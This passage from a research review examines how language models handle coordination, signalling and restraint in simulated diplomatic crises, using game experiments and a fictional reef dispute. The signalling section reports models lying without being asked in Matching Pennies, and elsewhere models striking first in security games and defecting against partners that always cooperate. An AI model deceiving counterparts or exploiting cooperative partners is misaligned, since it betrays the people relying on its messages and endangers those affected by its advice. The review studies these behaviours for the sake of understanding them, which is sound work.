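In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 16 models and 301 people in the United States. They asked open-ended questions such as "name any city in the world". When asked only for a valid answer, two copies of a model agreed 58% of the time and two people agreed 14% of the time. When asked to match each other's answers, the copies agreed 72% of the time and the people 31%.

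The models did respond to the goal, however. Asked for any positive number, they answered "1" 5.8% of the time, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. About two-fifths of Schelling's respondents had also chosen 1. Models did worse when the task was to give different answers. Copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

### Where models and people see different things

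The questions the models failed show what kind of salience they miss. One offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly went for 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list, which does make it unique but is something few people would notice.

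Aharon and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by four kinds of prominence: having a feature no other option has, being the only option without some feature, being in the middle, and being an extreme. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B favoured options in the middle, while people used a wider mix. In a border dispute, a model with this preference might propose the midpoint while both governments are thinking of a river. But the finding comes from one model's answers and another model's sorting, so it may not hold for models in general.

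Raising GPT-oss's reasoning effort from low to medium or high did not consistently improve its score and sometimes lowered it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list. Because the order was random, this rule could not reliably lead two players to the same answer.

The culture prompt helped much more. In the Nottingham version, the model was told that it and its partner were both from the city, and was asked for the choice that people there would make. On the question about times of the week, this raised the "coordinate" score to 4.74 out of 5, and almost every answer was Saturday night. The prompt also changed the partner from a language model to a human, which could account for some of the gain but seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they faced "another person" made little difference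 to how often they agreed.

The prompt sometimes backfired. Given the list of years, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, which is true but isn't the local fact that most people had in mind.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model agrees with people. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. When a prompt recommended the option least like the others, the models scored 2.86 by choosing Ontario, the only one outside the United States, so a person and a model would usually have chosen different answers.

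Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by pooling human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. In the "coordinate" condition, pooling lowered the Nottingham score by 0.87, from 2.18 for people alone to about 1.31. If half the pool was human, a quarter of random pairs were two humans, a quarter were two copies of the model and half were mixed. Even if the copies had matched each other no more often than chance, the mixed pairs could have scored only about 1.03, roughly what random choice gives. With the culture prompt, the loss shrank from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam. So telling a model whose expectations matter brings it closer to those people, though a gap remains.

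Most of these models are old by late 2026 standards. Aharon and colleagues plot scores for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in their appendix, but they base their main analysis on open models because they could read those models' full reasoning.

### The Bargaining Table

In the questions above, both players want the same thing. The Bargaining Table, the other game that Aharon and colleagues used, adds a conflict of interest. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a 9 × 9 board, with discs of different values scattered around it. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to blue or to orange. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

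One board has five discs worth 12 points in total. If each disc goes to the nearer player, both players earn 6 points. If both claim every disc, each loses 2.4. All 32 ways to divide the discs without a dispute are Nash equilibria, including the one that gives every disc to the orange player. Distance makes one division stand out, much as a river makes one border stand out on a map.

Aharon and colleagues combined the models' choices with those that 93 university students made in a 2020 study by Mizrahi and colleagues. The table shows total scores over ten boards when different players took the blue side against the human orange players. The discs were worth 104 points in total.

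| Blue player | Blue's score | Human orange players' score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Program trained on human choices | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The language model did better than the human blue players, and so did its human partners. On average, the larger GPT-oss-120B earned about the same as GPT-oss-20B, but its human partners earned 32.0 instead of 18.8, because the two sides fought over fewer discs. Higher reasoning effort again made little difference.

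Governments don't always want an adviser to seek a cooperative result. When Aharon and colleagues told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff, its average score fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. The model evidently didn't find a way to exploit its partners, although the results of the program that claimed every disc show that one existed.

But that program's success depends on the students having made their choices years earlier, which meant they could not react to being exploited. A real rival would soon learn to expect greed and might respond with greed, and two players who both claim every disc lose 20.8 points each. The Bargaining Table therefore shows that a model can find a reasonable division when interests partly conflict, but not whether it could defend that division against someone who contests it.

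### From copies of a model to a foreign government

A foreign government is not a copy of the adviser's model, and it may not use a model at all. Even two different models agree less often than two copies of the same model. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models matched 52% of the time, compared with 72% for copies.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a failure happens. In one of its games, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Removing the wall is the best choice with a stranger, because the players have never agreed what the light means.

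In one game, Alice used a light to signal a cat or a dog to Bob without an agreed code. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning for the light, then switched it on for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light to mean a dog and called this "the natural convention". States can misread each other's signals in the same way. A navy might pull back half its ships to show restraint, and its rival might think they are regrouping for an attack.

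Hayler and colleagues improved the results by adding a short instruction to avoid any choice that relies on an arbitrary convention. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time. But the instruction also made both models too cautious in a ten-round version, where players had time to develop a code. They took the safe 50 points, although they had averaged 83 and 96 without the instruction.

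Results for newer models are mixed. In the single-round game, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

The best recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play cooperative games and tested each program only with copies of itself. The programs were then paired with partners from separate runs. On one layout of a cooking game, programs from a standard training method scored 154 with their own partners but −55 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with their own partners and 137 with unfamiliar ones. Programs written by different model families also worked well together.

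So the leading models of late 2026 can find strategies that work with an unfamiliar partner, at least when they have time to experiment. But in these games both players know the rules and share a single score. A rival government, by contrast, may gain by pretending not to recognise an obvious limit, or by insisting that a different one is obvious.

Governments also differ from each other in what they expect. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014) reports an online experiment with over 1,000 people. Players could settle on an equal split or on one of two very unequal splits with a slightly higher total. Players in India chose the unequal splits significantly more often than players in the United States. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the two groups also had different expectations of the other player. In a crisis between two such countries, the adviser would need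 to know what each government expects and what each believes about the other, so a prompt about "human culture" would not be enough.

Players answering these questions also have a narrower choice than governments in a dispute. In the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, every player sees the same few options. In the open-ended questions used by Ballestero and colleagues, players see no list but are still told to name a city or a number. In the dispute between Arda and Belmar over the reef, nobody tells the two governments what kind of limit to look for. Arda might keep its warships at home and send only the coast guard, while Belmar keeps all its ships west of a channel. Both limits are clear, but each government might miss the other's and conclude that its own restraint had not been returned.

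Aharon and colleagues ran one experiment without a list. They gave a model a terrain map and the starting point of a search for a missing hiker, and asked it to predict where searchers had found the person. Across 65 real incidents, the best prompt about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where GPT-5.5 judged that the person had been near a prominent feature, the error fell from 2,580 metres to 2,410. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing where the person was found, so a real search team would not have known when to use the prompt. The task also had no second player trying to anticipate the model's choice.

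A more relevant test for a government would give the same map and briefing to a model and to officials from two countries. Each would write down the limit that the other side was likely to observe, without choosing from a list. The testers would then count how often the model's answers matched the officials' and exclude matches between copies of the model.

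## Costly signals and cheap talk

A focal point can show two governments where to stop, but neither can tell how hard the other would fight to hold that line. In the dispute over the reef, Belmar might accept Arda's patrols if it knew Arda would rather fight than leave. Arda's word alone will not convince Belmar, so Arda has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing.

### What makes a cost convincing

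Such an act is a costly signal, and it works if it costs too much for a bluffer but not for a resolved state. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a resolved Arda, which cares a great deal about the reef, and 4 to an unresolved one. A naval exercise that costs 6 leaves the resolved Arda 4 better off and the unresolved one 2 worse off, so only the resolved Arda holds it and Belmar can tell the two apart. Any cost between 4 and 10 would do the same. At a cost of 3 both would hold the exercise, and at 12 neither would, so Belmar would learn nothing in either case.

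Spending alone is therefore not a signal. If Arda spends 6 on a harbour that will earn the money back, an unresolved Arda would build it too. The 5 points Alice gave up in the cat-and-dog game were not a signal either, because giving them up only let Bob see the animal, and he learned nothing about Alice from it.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want similar things. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits the economists Crawford and Sobel with showing that costless messages can be more precise when interests are closer. Two captains who both want to avoid a collision can believe each other's radio calls. Trager also cites work by Sartori on how needing a reputation for honest bargaining makes threats more credible. A government that bluffs today will find it harder to convince anyone next year, which gives it a reason not to lie.

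A rival can also learn from evidence that nobody sent on purpose, which the political scientist Robert Jervis called an index. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he contrasted cheap signals of what an actor intends with indices of what it will do, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor to fake. If most of Arda's fishing fleet works around the reef, Belmar can see that Arda has a lot to lose, whatever its diplomats say.

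### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot get back, as Arda does with its exercise. It ties its hands when it does something that will harm it later, but only if a rival challenges it and it backs down. The usual example is a public threat, which creates an audience cost. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea to Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States was looking for ways to make believable threats to fight for distant interests.

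The vow that Arda's president made on television ties Arda's hands. Suppose an unresolved Arda gains 4 if Belmar yields, and loses 6 if Belmar stands firm and the president has to back down. If Belmar yields with probability *q*, the bluff is worth

4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 6,

so it pays only if Belmar yields more than 60% of the time. The more often vows work, the larger the audience cost has to be to stop bluffing. If Belmar yields to 80% of vows, a cost of 6 is far too small, and it would take a cost of 16 to make the bluff worthless.

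A resolved Arda never incurs this cost, because it fights if Belmar challenges it, but the exercise costs Arda 6 even if Belmar gives way at once. This difference helps explain why leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands.

But tying hands also makes war more likely, because a vow can create resolve instead of revealing it. Suppose that fighting would leave an unresolved Arda 5 worse off than giving up the reef. Without the vow, it would give up the reef. Once it has made the vow, backing down carries a penalty of 6, so it fights.

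Fearon's leaders also never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged that this was a puzzle, since real leaders sometimes do.

Real signals usually mix the two kinds. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO put about 40,000 troops under its own command in the east of the alliance, and its secretary general said this sent "a very clear message to Moscow". The deployment cost money, but it also improved the alliance's chances in a war and made a retreat more embarrassing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) notes that even Fearon found few pure examples of sunk costs.

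Quek added two more kinds by asking separately when a state pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building a base in an ally's territory |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Running the base each year |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it carries out the threat | Moving ammunition forward that it would need in a war |
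| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | A public vow |

He then tested all four on people. For three of them, a low cost made a signal no more credible than a free one, while a high cost made it much more credible. The fourth, reducible costs, made a signal more credible even when they were low. The jump in credibility for the other three fits the arithmetic above, in which an exercise that costs less than 4 is no more informative than a press release. An adviser that recommends an inexpensive gesture as a compromise between doing nothing and doing a lot may be recommending a waste of money.

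### The dispute over audience costs

The theory of tied hands assumes that somebody punishes a leader for an empty threat. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for such punishment in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of it.

Their opponents can reply that the evidence would look like this even if audience costs were large. A leader who expects severe punishment avoids threats he may have to drop, so historians will find few punished leaders. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* therefore treats how to detect these costs as a separate dispute. Researchers have often used a country's democracy score as a proxy for audience costs, assuming that voters do the punishing. But Slantchev (2012) pointed out in *Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, a reply to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, that the theory does not specify which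 kinds of government can generate audience costs, so a finding that democracies gain no advantage from public threats would not refute it.

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two camps in their review of the evidence, *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. They cite several studies consistent with audience costs, but find less evidence that the costs are usually large enough to commit a leader to fight.

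In their model, a large audience cost can stop bluffing, or it can lock an unresolved state into a war, as in the example where backing down costs 6 and fighting costs 5. A small one does neither, so unresolved states bluff, rivals learn to test them, and a rival sometimes tests a state that was serious. As a result, small audience costs lead to more wars than sunk costs do. If Snyder and Borghard are right that audience costs are small, a government that relies on a public vow may risk a challenge without gaining much credibility.

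Some governments avoid the public altogether. Trager describes work by Kurizaki showing that states make threats in private so as not to inflame opinion in the country they are threatening. (A later section covers how audience costs make retreat harder.)

### When a costly act shows weakness

Sawada and colleagues also show that a costly act can mean the opposite of what it normally does. In their proposal, a state commits itself to a public rule before it knows how much a future dispute will matter to it. The rule fixes how the state will signal its resolve once it knows, but does not oblige it to fight.

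Without a rule, a resolved Arda has to spend at least 4 to stop an unresolved Arda from copying it. A rule makes copying impossible, so the signal only has to be visible. Suppose the cheapest visible exercise costs 1. Arda could commit to holding it only when resolved, so that the exercise shows resolve, as it usually would, or only when unresolved, so that staying in port shows resolve.

Which rule is better depends on how likely Arda is to be resolved. If the chance is 80%, Arda expects to spend at least 3.2 without a rule, 0.8 with the usual rule and only 0.2 with the reversed one. If the chance is 30%, the usual rule costs 0.3 and the reversed one 0.7. Above 50%, the reversed rule costs less, because Arda saves money when the costly act signals the less likely case. Either rule leaves the risk of war the same as with ordinary sunk-cost signals, since Belmar ends up equally well informed.

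Sawada and colleagues suggest two ways to make such a rule binding: laws and automated systems. Their closest real example is the American alert system, which ties prepared military measures to levels of threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would take any lowering of the alert as a sign, but he also wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts.

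The reversed rule is much harder to enforce than an alert system. An unresolved Arda would save 1 and gain 4 by breaking it and staying in port. So the rule works only if somebody other than the president carries it out and Belmar is sure of that. Somebody also has to measure Arda's resolve, which Arda may not know.

Even so, the result is useful for testing whether an adviser understands signalling, which here means working out what rule Arda was following. Most writing about crises treats exercises and mobilisations as signs of strength, and a model that has learned only this association will misread Arda.

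### False messages in simple games

Research on models has concentrated on cheap talk. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models lie without being asked to. Each of 18 models chose option A or B and wrote a message to the other player, knowing that the other player would choose afterwards. Taylor and Bergen ran every condition 144 times per model and counted a message as false if it named the option the model had not chosen.

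The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player can gain by lying if the other believes the lie. Three comparison situations gave players less reason to lie: a game where every payoff is zero, a version of Matching Pennies where the other player has already chosen, and Stag Hunt, where both players do best by choosing A together but B is safe.

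All 18 models sent some false messages. Eleven sent significantly more in Matching Pennies than in the game with no payoffs, and eleven sent more when the message could still affect the other player's choice. Most models lied more often when lying could help them, so they were not just mixing up the two letters.

The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50%. Theory recommends the same rate against a rational opponent, because a message that is false half the time gives the opponent no information. A government that received messages from such a model should ignore them.

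The difference was smaller in Stag Hunt, where only four models lied significantly less than in Matching Pennies. When models did lie, they usually announced A, the cooperative option, and then chose B, the safe one (244 trials, compared with 66 the other way round). Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves while encouraging the other player to cooperate. A state does much the same when it proposes mutual disarmament but hides a reserve of missiles.

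Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt significantly reduced lying in eight models. It eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often.

The models are old, and the list includes Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. But those that scored better on two separate reasoning tests also adjusted their lying more to the situation, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.59 in the four significant comparisons. Versions trained to reason at length lied more in Matching Pennies than their ordinary counterparts. This is a reason to expect more strategic messages from newer models, although developers may have trained them differently since. (A later section compares what models announce with what they do in simulated nuclear crises.)

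### How models respond to messages

Taylor and Bergen tested only the sender. A model advising Belmar would more often be on the other end, deciding how much to believe.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 pairs of players through ten rounds of four games, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one where both players' interests align. The players were four small models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. They changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated more and earned more when they had messages.

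Most of this fall came from two models that behaved strangely without messages. Qwen switched its move at every opportunity in 91.5% of those runs, and Granite did so in 83.2%. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

To find out what the messages contributed, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the latest message. The partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Qwen's own message, labelled as the partner's, lowered it by 13.1. Irrelevant text labelled as the partner's raised it by 8.2. So a message had to make sense in the game to lower switching, but it made little difference whether the partner had written it. A receiver trying to learn the partner's intentions should not respond that way.

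Another experiment gives a better impression of the models. Lorè and colleagues gave them either a selfish or a cooperative message after the partner had either cooperated or defected. In Gemma, replacing the cooperative message with the selfish one shifted expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction after cooperation and by 24.3 points in the other after defection. The models evidently read words against the partner's record, which is the beginning of checking a signal. But the experiment measured how steadily a model played, so it cannot show whether the model believed the message. (The next section covers the effect of messages in a repeated security dilemma.)

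*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared games in which players based on four models sent each other ordinary language, numbers or random sequences. The messages changed the payoffs in most of the games, but in no predictable pattern. The numbers the models chose were not random, but people found them hard to interpret. If two governments let their models exchange messages, officials reading them may not be able to tell what the models are responding to.

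### Threats that cannot hurt

A threat also has to involve harm to the victim, and models do not always check that it does. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) came across this problem while studying surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI agent to draw threats away from things the owner values. For example, the owner could make the agent care about stopping rivals from burning their own money. A rival can then threaten to burn $100 instead of spending $100 on attacking the owner. If the agent refuses to give in and the rival carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

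The experiment used 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in the harmful version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote a pointless version of each threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They asked models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether to give in, and collected 20 answers per scenario.

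In early runs by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models never gave in to any threat. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, where the victim wouldn't mind the threatened action, as readily as to harmful ones. They do not report how often this happened, and they rewrote the prompt to prevent it, so their main results do not show how the models behave under the original prompt. They suspect that the training text contains few pointless threats because people seldom make them. A model may therefore respond to the wording of a threat as most victims would, without working out what it stands to lose.

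These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not make this mistake. But it matters for crisis advice, because a rival can make a threat sound severe without giving anything up. If Belmar threatened to recall an ambassador whom Arda was about to expel, a model that made the same mistake would advise Arda to offer something in return.

The main results concern how to make a model treat a surrogate threat like the equivalent harmful one. A simple instruction worked poorly and also changed the models' choices in unrelated situations involving burning money, by slightly over 5 percentage points when they reasoned first and by more than 10 when they did not. Further training worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate prompts, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the equivalent harmful threat, and then answered the translation without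 seeing the original.

The same three steps might help a model with the reversed signals that Sawada and colleagues describe. The model would translate "Arda held the exercise" into "Arda has revealed that it is unresolved" in one prompt, then give advice on the translated briefing in another. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### The missing tests

Two searches of a large archive of research papers turned up studies of cheap talk and purely theoretical work, but no experiment in which a model had to send or interpret a sunk-cost or hand-tying signal, the two kinds of costly signal considered here. A wider search might find one. For now, the evidence shows that models can lie strategically and that messages affect them, but not whether they know what makes a signal believable.

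The earlier numbers would make a simple test. A tester could describe the resolved and unresolved Arda, give the values 10 and 4, and ask what Belmar should conclude from an exercise that costs 6. The answer should change if the exercise costs 3, if Arda recovers what it spent, or if a law requires an unresolved Arda to hold the exercise. A model that simply associates expense with resolve would give the same answer every time.

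The tester could also put the model on Arda's side and ask for the least costly act that would convince Belmar. That act should cost just over 4. A model that proposes one costing 9 has understood that the signal must be costly but not why.

### When a model writes the letter

AI could also weaken signals between people. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, argue that people often use mental effort to show what they think or want. A detailed apology is convincing partly because the time it takes shows that the writer values the relationship, and the detail shows that the writer understands what went wrong. A language model can produce the same text in seconds for somebody who does neither.

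Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar had neither effect.

The effect depends on how far AI narrows the gap in effort between sincere and insincere senders. Suppose a careful letter of reassurance takes a sincere government 4 units of effort and an insincere one 8, and being believed is worth 5 to either. Only the sincere government writes the letter. If a model halves the effort, to 2 and 4, both governments write it and the reader cannot tell them apart. If being believed were worth only 3, the insincere government still would not write it, so the letter can support a small claim but no longer a large one. If the effort falls to the same level for both, the letter cannot distinguish them, whatever the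 claim.

The best objection is that states did not rely on well-written letters to prove their resolve even before language models existed. Better drafting would not have made Russia's warning of July 1914 any more convincing in Berlin. Exercises, mobilisations and public vows are convincing because of what the sender gives up or risks by making them, and a language model does little to reduce either. A president who abandons a vow made on television looks just as weak if a model wrote the speech.

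This objection is persuasive for threats but weaker for reassurance. A government that wants to show it has no plans to attack can often offer little except words and small gestures. A long personal letter from one leader to another may have carried some weight because it took effort. AI drafting may also remove a few of Jervis's indices. A hurried, badly argued note can reveal that a foreign ministry is panicking or divided, and a model would tidy it up.

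Governments can partly make up for this by talking in person. Wojtowicz and DeDeo compare a convincing apology to a method from cryptography in which one side proves it knows something by answering questions it could not have answered otherwise. Someone writing a letter has to anticipate every question, and a model can help with that. An envoy who has to explain in person what Arda would do if Belmar's ships came back has much less time to consult one.

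## Restraint that depends on the other side's restraint

A government that cannot prove its peaceful intentions in a letter can try to show them by holding back. Restraint means choosing to use less force than one could, usually on condition that the rival does the same. Suppose Arda has missile boats that could drive Belmar's ships from the reef, but it keeps them in port and sends only the coast guard. Belmar can see that the boats are in port, but they could be there for several reasons.

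| Why the boats stay in port | What Arda does if Belmar opens fire |
|---|---|
| Restraint: Arda holds them back as long as Belmar holds back too | Sends the boats |
| Passivity: Arda would not use them whatever happened | Nothing |
| Weakness: the boats cannot fight | Nothing that works |
| Appeasement: Arda hopes to satisfy Belmar by giving way | Gives way further |
| Being deterred: Arda fears what Belmar would do if they sailed | Keeps them in port while that threat stands |

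Belmar therefore has to see that Arda could have used the boats, and believe that Arda will use them if Belmar fires. Arda could exercise the boats far from the reef, bring them home, and say what would make it send them out again. If Arda hides the boats instead, it is still holding back, but Belmar has no reason to do the same.

Holding back without a believable threat can invite an attack. In one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a small reasoning model played an opponent that always cooperated. Once the model was confident of this, its inclination to defect surged. (A later section covers restraint read as weakness in simulated nuclear crises.)

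### The limits kept in Korea

During the Korean War, American bombers could reach the air bases in Manchuria that Chinese and Soviet pilots flew from, but Washington forbade raids across the border. Chinese and Soviet aircraft mostly avoided attacking the port of Pusan and the bases in Japan that supplied the American side.

The American limit fits most of the definition. The United States was clearly able to do more, because the same air force was destroying North Korea's cities. Its restraint was also visibly a choice, since General Douglas MacArthur argued publicly for a wider war and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951. Later that month, Washington authorised raids on the Manchurian bases if the enemy launched a major air attack from outside Korea. This made the limit conditional, but the order was secret, so Beijing had to guess the condition. After the armistice in 1953, the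 sixteen countries that had sent troops warned publicly that a renewed war would probably not stay within Korea.

Other explanations are also partly true. Truman's government feared that bombing Manchuria would bring the Soviet Union fully into the war, so it was partly deterred. China's fighters had a short range, so weakness may explain some of its caution. Motives like these are hard to separate even decades later, so an adviser can more usefully ask what the other side would do if the limit no longer held.

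### When the threat of retaliation is enough

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows when conditional restraint is worthwhile. In each round, two sides choose whether to hold back or attack. Each earns 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

Attacking pays in a single round, but now suppose that the game repeats and each side will answer any attack by attacking forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let *d* be the weight a side puts on the next round compared with this one. Holding back forever is worth

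3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

while attacking now is worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Restraint is worth at least as much as attacking if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.5. An attack gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so restraint holds if each round counts at least half as much as the one before.

The weight *d* depends on how patient a side is and how likely the game is to continue. If a patient side expects a 10% chance of the game ending after each round, *d* is 0.9, and holding back is worth 30 compared with 14 for attacking. If the chance is 75%, *d* is 0.25, and attacking is worth more, about 5.3 compared with 4 for holding back.

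Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it sustains restraint only if each side gives the future more weight. A side that attacks once and then accepts a round of punishment earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so restraint requires *d* to be at least two-thirds. Grim trigger works with a lower *d*, but a single accident would end restraint for good.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Restraint also requires that the victim survive an attack and be able to retaliate.

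### A game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested models in a repeated security dilemma, a game in which each side may attack out of fear that the other will. In each round, the players choose "attack" or "do nothing" at the same time. Any attack ends the game, so the victim cannot hit back. The prompt ranks the outcomes in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma but assigns them no numbers.

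Four models each played 20 games per treatment, for 80 games per treatment and 320 in all. In the baseline, two players did not know how many rounds there would be. The other treatments each made one change: adding a third player, telling the players there were exactly ten rounds, or letting them post public messages. Every game stopped after ten rounds if nobody attacked. The table shows how often games ended in war.

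| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Each change moved the war rate in the direction theory predicts. Adding a third player raises the rate partly because any one of the three can start a war. But individual players also became more aggressive, with about 62% attacking in the three-player games compared with 49% in the baseline.

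Most wars started in the first round: 51 of 52 in the baseline, 59 of 65 with three players, 60 of 80 with a known end, and 33 of 34 with messages.

Chupilkin attributes the lower war rate with messages to signalling and reciprocity, but players couldn't read each other's messages until the next round. Only one baseline game that continued past the first round ended in war, so the difference in war rates arose almost entirely before anyone had read a message. The prospect of talking, or just the mention of it in the prompt, probably made the models less likely to attack.

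Some of the messages were still inventive. One GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would remove the advantage of surprise if both kept the rule. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) found that communication did make war less likely in human experiments.

The war rates are weaker evidence about restraint than they appear, because the first attack ends the game and no player can show that it would have retaliated. Sonnet's peaceful baseline games could reflect conditional restraint or passivity. The prompt also doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over the rounds. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is always the better choice, so GPT-5 was not clearly wrong to attack. The game does test how a model responds when a surprise attack could leave it helpless.

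People also strike first in such situations. In the game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), a player can wipe out most of the other's earnings and remove their power to strike back. Striking earns the player nothing, yet *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80% of participants did it out of fear. The 2019 experiment restored retaliation, so that a strike between equally armed players destroyed both. Strikes were far more common when one player started with an advantage that the other could not match.

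A third option, besides attacking and doing nothing, can also reduce attacks. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, had people play a single-round game. When both players could attack, 57% did, compared with 32% when the other player could not. In a second game, players could also disable all attacks at a small cost to both sides. When both players could attack, 46% chose this option and only 13% attacked. Chupilkin's models had no such third option.

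Models cooperate much more in some games that allow retaliation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing when it would end, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%. That experiment differed from Chupilkin's in other ways too, so the chance to retaliate may not explain the whole gap.

### When both sides know the end

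The threat of retaliation stops deterring attacks when both sides know which round is last. Nobody can punish an attack in round ten, so both sides should attack then. Restraint in round nine can't prevent that attack, so both should attack in round nine as well. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Gemini wrote it out in full before attacking.

People seldom play this way once they have some practice. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed three experiments with ten-round games. The average round of first defection ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 in people's first game and from 5.5 to 7.4 in their last. The models started every game without experience and first attacked in round 2.7 on average, within the range for beginners. The comparison is loose, because a defection in those experiments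 did not end the game.

Longer experience does not necessarily destroy cooperation either. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week, players defected progressively earlier in each game, and then the timing stabilised. About 40% of players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, although they earned less than the others.

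Players like these can make cooperation sensible even for a selfish player. In a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival might either always attack or hold back until attacked. Always attacking scores 10 against the first type and 14 against the second, while holding back until attacked scores 9 and 30. Restraint therefore risks 1 point to gain 16, and it has the higher expected score if the chance of meeting the second type is above 1 in 17, or about 6%.

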